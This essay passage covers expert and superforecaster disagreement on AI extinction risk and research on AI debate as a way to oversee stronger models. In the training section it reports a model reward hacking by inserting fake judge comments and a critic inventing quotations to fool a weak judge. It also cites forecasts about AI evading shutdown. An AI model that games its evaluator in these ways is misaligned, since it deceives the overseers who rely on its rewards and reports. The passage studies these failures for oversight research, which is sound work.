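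Xiyue's categories overlap when people disagree about the facts. An assembly can hardly decide whether the risk from AI is acceptable without some idea of how large it is, and its members would have to get that from a briefing. They could instead set a limit without knowing the size of the risk, such as forbidding any system with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, but the decision would then pass to whoever estimates that chance. Development could continue under David Thorstad's estimate of one in five million, but would have to stop under the median estimate of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

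## Do experts and forecasters agree more after arguing at length?

The people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe most carefully don't agree on it either. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts and use them in policy, has twice had people with opposing estimates argue for weeks or months. In both projects, most participants kept their original views.

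### A tournament with rewards for persuasion

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate probability forecasts in tournaments. Participants estimated risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change in four stages. They forecast first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

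The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for giving reasons that made other participants' forecasts more accurate. Unlike speakers in an Oxford-style debate, participants therefore had an incentive to move each other towards the truth, though it was weaker on questions about 2100, whose answers nobody can check yet.

The tournament also aimed to make people state their initial estimates of existential risks. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the tournament's researchers, says that policy debates assume these risks are large enough to matter, but people rarely say how large they think the risks are.

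The numbers turned out to be far apart. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), report that neither group persuaded the other much. These were the medians for AI at the end:

| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every cause of extinction, but the difference was much larger for AI than for nuclear weapons or disease.

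Some readers blamed the tournament's design. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Damien Laird noticed that teams posted fewer comments as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey, a participant who took AI seriously, admitted he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent progress was hype, so he wasn't ready to argue with them.

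### Eight weeks on one question

FRI tried to address these complaints in its second project, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree choose together the questions and methods that could settle their dispute. In April and May 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI discussed a single question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They counted extinction as a catastrophe, and any collapse that kept humanity below a million people, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years.

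The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. FRI found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that divided them. They also argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when exchanges became combative. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists from organisations including DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

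| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 points to about 20, but argument may have had little to do with it. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% because one person, who was in the middle of the group both before and after, changed their mind. This participant said the risk was being taken more seriously than expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to react. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited such responses, and these three account for 38 of the 55 percentage points in total reductions across the group. FRI had no control group of people who followed the news that spring without joining the project.

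Argument did change some minds. The most worried participant went from 65% to 55%, partly because the forum discussions made it seem more likely that AI could take over without wiping people out. One sceptic with a tiny estimate saw about a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upwards. A Bayesian can't expect her own probability to rise, so the sceptic realised that the estimate must already be too low and raised it tenfold. The same person later changed it again, "with frankly very little in the way of logic", and finished at one in a million, 100 times the original figure, though even a hundredfold change may not mean much when the probabilities are this small.

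Scientists who take part in adversarial collaborations don't often convert each other either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers. But scientists can often run a new experiment together, while FRI's participants mostly had only each other's reasoning and existing evidence.

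### Measuring the value of a crux

Nobody could settle the question about 2100, so the participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger dispute. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants then spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. All but one would resolve by around 2030.

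A useful crux needs an uncertain answer that would make a real difference. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two requirements in a measure they call the value of information. In one of their examples, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and if it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%. Her two possible estimates must average out to her present one, so if it doesn't happen, she must go down to

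(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 0.157

or 15.7%. The size of a change from an old estimate p to a new estimate q is

D = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is how much Alice expects her logarithmic score to improve from using q instead of p, if q is the right probability. The value of the crux is the average of D over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. With logarithms to base 10, the calculation is:

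| Does it happen by 2030? | Alice's probability | Her new estimate | D | Probability × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 35% | 28% | 0.0080 | 0.0028 |
| No | 65% | 15.7% | 0.0027 | 0.0017 |

Rosenberg and colleagues compare the crux's value, 0.0045, with that of a perfect crystal ball, which would move Alice's forecast from 20% straight to 0% or 100%. The crystal ball has a value of 0.217, so the crux provides about 2% of the most she could learn.

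Using logarithms keeps the sceptics' changes visible. A move from 0.1% to 0.2% is only a tenth of a percentage point, but it doubles the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this change often matters more than a move from 15% to 18%.

### The cruxes they found

No question was worth much to the typical member of either group. The table gives the median value of six cruxes as a share of the crystal ball's:

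| By 2030 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 0% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 0% | 2.04% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| Top superforecasters expect technology that could cause extinction by 2100 | 0.45% | 0% |
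| AI solves one of a list of famous open problems in mathematics | 0% | 0.29% |

The question that each person found most informative did somewhat better. The median such question was 9.5% as informative as knowing the outcome for certain among sceptics, and 5.3% among the concerned.

Each group would learn most from seeing its own kind of experts change their minds. The median sceptic would learn nothing if alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, changed theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues don't think this is simple deference. People probably assume that if someone whose reasoning they trust has changed sides by 2030, there must be new evidence that would persuade them too.

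The mathematics question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or one of the Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems still open in 2023. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance, and the concerned group 10%. Both groups also said how high they would put the risk from AI if this happened. Their medians were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned group, the same as at the end of the project, so their disagreement about risk did not depend on whether AI would make such progress in mathematics.

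The crux most likely to bring the groups together was the one about replication and shutdown. It asks whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation will find by the end of 2030 that leading models have all three abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated its effect on each of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The pair in the middle have the pseudonyms Blake and Yael:

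| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thinks there is a 15% chance that evaluators will find the abilities, and Yael thinks there is a 31.5% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these into 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, so resolving the crux should narrow the gap by about one point. On their logarithmic measure, it removes 5.35% of the disagreement. The gap narrows only if evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes less worried, and it widens if they do find the abilities.

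Even that one point depends on whose probabilities are right. Yael can't expect her own estimate to fall on average, and using her probability of 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. Using Blake's 15%, it shrinks to 20.9 points, so Blake expects events to move Yael's estimate partly toward his.

These conditional forecasts may not be reliable. One question asked whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. The concerned participants' median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe if this happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent an hour on a nearly identical one. The disasters raised their estimate of the risk in the first case and lowered it in the second. Many of them also didn't expect new AI policies to change their estimates much, yet some then lowered their estimates because policymakers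 were paying attention.

### Why did they still disagree?

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two Bayesians who start with the same probabilities can't hold different estimates for an event once those estimates are common knowledge. This is a strong condition, since each must know the other's estimate, know that the other knows theirs, and so on. FRI's participants could see each other's estimates and mostly kept their own. Either they started from different assumptions, or they didn't treat the other side's estimate as good evidence.

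Poor engagement explains less of the disagreement than the tournament's critics thought. At the end of the project, each group listed the other's best arguments much as the other group did. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against poor engagement in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion. Moderate seems right, because someone can list an argument correctly without thinking hard about whether it is true, and the concerned group spent well under half as long on the project as the sceptics. All 11 sceptics had also been through the tournament and still put the chance of extinction below 1%, so FRI had selected people whom argument had already failed to persuade.

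Different time horizons explain more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The sceptics thought a few important tasks would still need people, robots would improve slowly, and society might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

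When FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, the groups' totals over 1,000 years were fairly close. The set included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 out of 10:

| When a bad outcome occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At some point in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

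The rows don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. The groups agree less than the similar totals suggest, since one person could be thinking mainly of extinction and another of a miserable surveillance state. The groups also disagreed about what powerful AI would do even if it arrived when expected. The median chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12% among the concerned and about 0.02% among the sceptics.

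Much of the disagreement comes from different starting assumptions. The sceptics start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and think a long list of things must go wrong for everyone to die. The concerned start from what happened to other species, such as large mammals on most continents, after humans arrived, and think a long list of things must go right for people to survive. If each list has five independent items, each with a 50% chance, all five happen about 3% of the time. The risk of extinction is then about 3% on the sceptics' view and 97% on the concerned view. Discussing any single item further won't help much if people disagree about what happens by default.

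People who start this far apart also remain far apart after accepting a lot of the same evidence. If one person starts at 0.1% and another at 25%, and both accept a finding that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten, they end at about 1% and 77%. The gap between them triples even though they responded to the finding in the same way. To move from 0.1% to 25%, the sceptic would need evidence that multiplies the odds by about 333.

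The remaining explanation is that the available evidence can't yet show which side is right. One question asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and their ranges didn't overlap. The outcome still wouldn't be a clear test of their views on AI risk, because participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 said it would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. Some thought it would show that people could control very powerful AI, and others thought it would mean that dangerous AI was close.

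*Why They Disagree*, a study of arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, separates definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. By that classification, the growth rate is a factual matter that will be known by 2070, but whether rapid growth is a good sign depends on a causal premise. Both groups could agree on the growth rate and still disagree about what it means for the risk.

### Who was right about the near term?

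Some of the tournament's other questions now have answers. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the 172 questions have resolved. Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
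|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If these had been four yes/no questions, the superforecasters' Brier score would have been 0.82 and the experts' 0.58, both much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. But the errors aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI progress was likely to miss all four.

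Although the experts did better on AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The experts were further off on green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the true figure was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did, while the superforecasters expected 32 times as much. The experts may have understood AI better, or they may just have expected most technologies to advance quickly, which happened to be right about AI.

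Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules: predict no change, or extend the current trend. Such rules work well for rare events that don't happen and quantities that change slowly, which many of the questions were about.

The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. This shows the benefit of pooling forecasts, which doesn't require discussion. To find out whether discussion helped, researchers would need to compare the accuracy of each person's first and last forecasts. FRI's summary of the results instead compares groups of people and simple rules, so it doesn't show whether months of argument made anyone more accurate. Discussion could even reduce the benefit of pooling, because a median works best when people make different mistakes,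 and teammates may come to make the same ones.

The scores also give no reason to trust the forecasters who were worried about extinction either more or less than the others. The correlations between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. But 38 questions on several subjects are a rough test of skill, so these results don't prove that accuracy is irrelevant.

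### From benchmark scores to extinction

The experts came closer than the superforecasters on AI, so their estimate of extinction risk from AI deserves a little more weight, but the effect is small. Suppose a reader starts by giving equal weight to the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, which average 1.7%. The experts gave the AI results about 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the reader treats those results as a single test and increases the experts' weight accordingly, her estimate rises to about 2.3%. Trusting the experts completely would raise it only to 3%, far below the concerned group's 20% in 2023.

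This calculation also assumes that whoever is right about the speed of AI progress is right about the danger. The benchmark questions tested only predictions about speed. A forecaster could have predicted every benchmark score correctly and still be badly wrong about the other factors that affect the risk of extinction: what goals advanced AI systems develop, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how well people respond to early signs of trouble.

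Superforecasters earned their reputation over much shorter periods, too. In one set of tournaments, the average question was open for 214 days, and the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 are about 130 times as long. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research by their co-author Philip Tetlock, which found that experts could still beat simple historical averages on some questions over 25 years, but were much less accurate than over two years or less. They say there is no evidence that anyone forecasts technological change well over very long periods.

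A single probability can also hide how little evidence supports it. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a policy brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends separately assessing the strength of the evidence that a risk will occur and the strength of the evidence that it won't. Suppose the evidence gives 5% support to a catastrophe and 60% support to safety. The other 35% is ignorance, so the probability could reasonably be anywhere from 5% to 40%. Two people who estimate 10% and 30% could then agree about all the evidence and differ only in how they divide the 35% between catastrophe and safety. A good record on benchmark questions doesn't show which of them divides it better.

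More frequent forecasts should make it easier to see how experts respond to new evidence. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which follows a group of experts' forecasts over time. Researchers could also use repeated forecasts to apply Augenblick and Rabin's test for overreaction.

The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The question about replication and shutdown will resolve at about the same time. The median sceptic expects to raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators find that AI has all three abilities, and the median concerned participant expects to lower theirs from 25% to 22.8% if evaluators don't.

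## Does debate help a judge oversee an AI that knows more?

Researchers can test more directly whether argument leads a judge to the right answer by using questions whose answers they already know. Most who do this are looking for a way to oversee AI. Developers often train AI systems by rewarding answers that people rate highly, but this stops working once the answers are too complicated for people to rate. AI debate is meant to let a judge oversee a system that knows more than they do.

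Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system said the most true and useful things, and that system wins while the other loses. The systems learn to win over many rounds, much as the program AlphaZero became superhuman at Go by playing against itself. After training, people can use the systems' opening answers without holding a debate.

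Proponents hope that debate will make honesty the winning strategy. This requires lying to be harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say only experiments can establish whether that is true in a particular setting.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to find out how long a passport takes, rather than compare every destination. If Alice had switched to Hawaii instead, she would have lost, because switching concedes that Bali beat Alaska. Speakers in a public debate, however, can usually drop a weak point and move on.

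Counting prime numbers shows how much work this can save. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are really six. The rules make her divide her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. At least one of her two figures must be wrong, and Bob points to it. She then divides that half, and they continue until one number is left:

| Numbers in dispute | Primes, according to Alice | Actual primes |
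|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 and 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge can see that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. The judge only had to add a few small numbers and check one number. Doubling the range adds one step, so a dispute about a million numbers takes about 20 steps. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false figure to point to.

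### What the theory proves

Irving and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem about judges with limited time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. For a question n symbols long, that could mean n² or n³ steps but not 2ⁿ, which passes a billion when n is 30.

Suppose the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm. If a single AI supplies an answer with evidence, the judge can settle only questions whose answers have proofs short enough to check. A debate between two AI systems lets the same judge settle any question in PSPACE, the class of yes/no questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. One such question is whether the first player would win a turn-limited version of Go if both sides played perfectly. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger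 than the class of questions the judge can settle with a single AI.

Debate can settle such hard questions because the debaters take turns. Alice wins if she can make a statement and then answer whatever Bob replies, turn after turn, until the judge says yes. Computer scientists can write any PSPACE question in this form.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, that the judge never makes a mistake, and that the number of turns grows only polynomially. Irving and colleagues treat the theorem as an analogy, since people aren't algorithms and no practical AI could answer every question in PSPACE.

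Debate also requires that debaters can't fake the evidence they reveal. Two systems can't usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody sees the coin. In the paper's one experiment, a program had to identify handwritten digits from a few pixels. The debaters chose which pixels to show but couldn't alter them, and the program's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Debaters can't show a judge what a future AI will do, so the question of whether it would try to take control is more like the unseen coin.

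### Questions about a hidden text

The first tests of debate in natural language used hard reading-comprehension questions about long passages. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue for opposing answers, first in one round and then in two. Neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023, when they hid the passage from the judge and let the debaters quote short extracts. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in human consultancies to advisers who obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent could have quoted. Debates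 between copies of GPT-4 didn't help in the same way, perhaps because GPT-4 was not yet a good enough debater.

A year later, Akbir Khan and colleagues got good results with AI debaters, again hiding the passage from the judges. AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they heard no arguments.

Khan's team also varied how persuasive the debaters were. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that judges agreed with a more persuasive consultant more often, which lowers accuracy when the consultant is wrong. Suppose a consultant is right half the time, and judges accept its answer 80% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. The judges are then correct 75% of the time. If a more persuasive consultant raises those acceptance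 rates to 95% and 60%, the judges are correct only 67.5% of the time.

In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested AI judges on tasks including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. When the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone. It could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

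*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage on the reading questions also shrinks when the judge can see the passage. Some of the benefit must therefore have come from debaters finding the right sentence in a long text, which a search tool might also do. Elasky and colleagues also consider this form of consultancy an artificially weak comparison, because it can force an AI to defend an answer it wouldn't have given. Debate's win over it shows that an opponent protects a judge from an adviser who is wrong half the time, but not that a judge needs two AI systems if one is trying to be honest.

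### Judges who already have an opinion

Most people who go to a debate on AI risk already have some reason to favour one side, unlike judges answering questions about a passage they haven't seen. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and had them judge factual claims about it, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9% overall, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. After a debate, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

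Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a stricter test on 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably assume that US policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it restricted an existing market. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each specific claim in three turns of up to 100 words.

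| Human judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Group vote after a debate, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the gains from the ordinary debate and the group vote were statistically significant. The 16-point gain after the ordinary debate is less impressive than it looks, because these judges started well below the 50% they would have got by guessing between the two answers. As with unpopular positions in audience votes, their share of correct answers would have risen towards 50% even if judges who were right had been as likely to switch as judges who were wrong.

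If judges were equally likely to switch whether they started out right or wrong, the group wouldn't normally get past 50% correct. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 judges finished with the right answer, but guessing by coin toss would produce at least that many right answers about 9% of the time. The debate moved people away from a mistaken belief, but it's not clear that it left them more accurate than chance. Carro and colleagues also wrote the claims themselves and didn't have specialists check them.

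Judges who were more confident after a debate were more often right. When Carro and colleagues pooled the judges from the ordinary debates and the group sessions, 61.3% had the right answer. Among the 28% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right. Consultancy, which has no opposing speaker, made people more confident without making them more accurate. The Harvard event with Nate Soares also had no opposing speaker, so the rise in confidence there may not reflect greater accuracy.

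Discussing the debate in groups made no difference to accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after. The gain from voting came from combining separate judgments, as with the pooled forecasts in the existential-risk tournament.

### When the judge is another AI

People can't judge all the answers a system produces in training, so developers would have to leave most of the work to AI judges, whose record is mixed. When Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to AI judges without giving them any false beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

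Groups of AI judges can also talk each other out of the right answer. Carro and colleagues gave some members of each panel a true belief about the topic and others a false one. In panels of seven copies of the same model, minority members with the true belief gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted the right answer only 8.6% of the time. Unlike the students in Trouche and colleagues' puzzle groups, these judges tended to follow the majority. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and personas, where minority members gave up the right answer 11.1% of the time and adopted it 27.8% of the time.

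Elasky and colleagues studied when an opponent helps an AI judge. One model solved a coding problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs of models they tried, mainly because the rate at which the judge accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

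In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had the critic's objection, which it treated as testimony to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the explanation is plausible, because an objection such as "this program fails on the input 0" is useful mainly to a judge that tries the input.

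A single critique provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. If that holds more widely, the back and forth of debate may add little for a judge who can check the claim herself.

Average accuracy counts all of an AI judge's errors equally, however confident the judge was. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) proposes a measure that accounts for the judge's confidence when it chose a persuasive false answer. Confident errors are worse for oversight because nobody is likely to ask for a second opinion.

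### Training systems to win

Most of these experiments used models not trained to debate, although the 2018 proposal was about training. An early attempt to train debaters didn't make judges significantly more accurate. Samuel Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to report that doing so could improve accuracy, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

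In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash for a long period on competition-style mathematics problems. Its rewards depended on the verdicts of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers knew the answers but used them only to measure progress.

Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge, which researchers call reward hacking. It began inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did this in almost every solution. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

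In the debate version, a critic earned rewards for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The model didn't develop the same tricks, and its accuracy stayed near its peak:

| Source of the rewards | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also hears a critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. The stability probably matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

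But the critic also learned to fool the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. With a weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and used capital letters for emphasis. Rebuttals from the model that had solved the problem helped this judge, even though they also contained a lot of bluster. This differs from Elasky and colleagues' result, perhaps because the weakened judge couldn't check much on its own.

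Telling the critic to be honest had no lasting effect. After training, it behaved the same way whether it was instructed to confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against every solution, because the rewards had overridden the instructions. The researchers think debate training will probably teach debaters to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

In a separate test, they rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured, and it improved only slowly. The critic could learn to tell which solutions were right, so the hard part was persuading the judge. This is some evidence against the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the judge is weak. Mathematics should also be one of the easier subjects for honest debaters, because whether a calculation is wrong doesn't depend on who is judging it.

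### An argument that nobody can refute

Bob wins the prime-counting game because he can find Alice's false figure. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which he can't find the false claim. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which, so he will probably challenge a true one and lose.

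Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she can't reveal it. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose naturally in earlier experiments. A speaker on stage may run out of time to answer an argument, but in Alice's case no practical amount of time would be enough.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by setting rules that let an honest debater win with limited computing power. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge, which gives up the main attraction of the prime-counting game.

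In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still divides her argument into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one. Instead, he gives each claim a probability of being true. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. If she got the direction right, her reward depends on how wrong Bob was.

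Suppose one of the ten ranges contains a factor and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each of Alice's claims a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim she picks is probably true, so his estimate is only ten percentage points off. If she divides that range into ten and hides the flaw again, he will be off by about one point, so she gains little from a flaw she can't find.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low without using vastly more computing power than the prover, even if the prover's argument is obfuscated. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator, but only if the prover knows the answers to the smaller claims in its argument and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in those claims don't change the conclusion much.

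For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%. An argument with ten steps that must all hold is less stable, because a 1% chance of error at each step can add up to a 10% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

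Bob can defeat an unstable argument by giving low probabilities to many of its claims, even if all of them are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, and they would rather reject both. Both groups in the forecasting project made unstable arguments, because each relied on a long list of conditions that must all hold. Either group's argument could therefore be correct and still lose.

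Another limit is that Alice can offer only a few claims per round, because the amount of computation Bob must do grows so fast with their number. One factor in the bound on his computation is 512 with three claims per round and about a billion with ten. The proofs also assume that the human judgment used in the final step is correct. The way the paper's first version defined stability caused an error in its main theorem, which three of the current authors found and fixed.

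### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026 Geoffrey Irving, now chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that they took turns stating beliefs the other might reject, instead of starting from a motion, and used the height of a raised hand to show how strongly they disagreed. This was closer to the forecasters' search for cruxes than to an Oxford-style debate.

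Yudkowsky began with the difficulty of superalignment, the problem of getting AI that is far more capable than people to do what people want. He thought neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could solve it. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed how Resolution hopes to help and, after that, methods for overseeing AI systems more capable than their overseers.

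Research on AI debate can't settle the opening dispute because Yudkowsky's claim was about institutions. A company could have a sound method and still apply it badly or skip it to save time. Kenton and colleagues' critic dominated the game until they limited its length, and this problem was easy to notice because they had the correct answers. A developer working on problems without known answers might have missed it.

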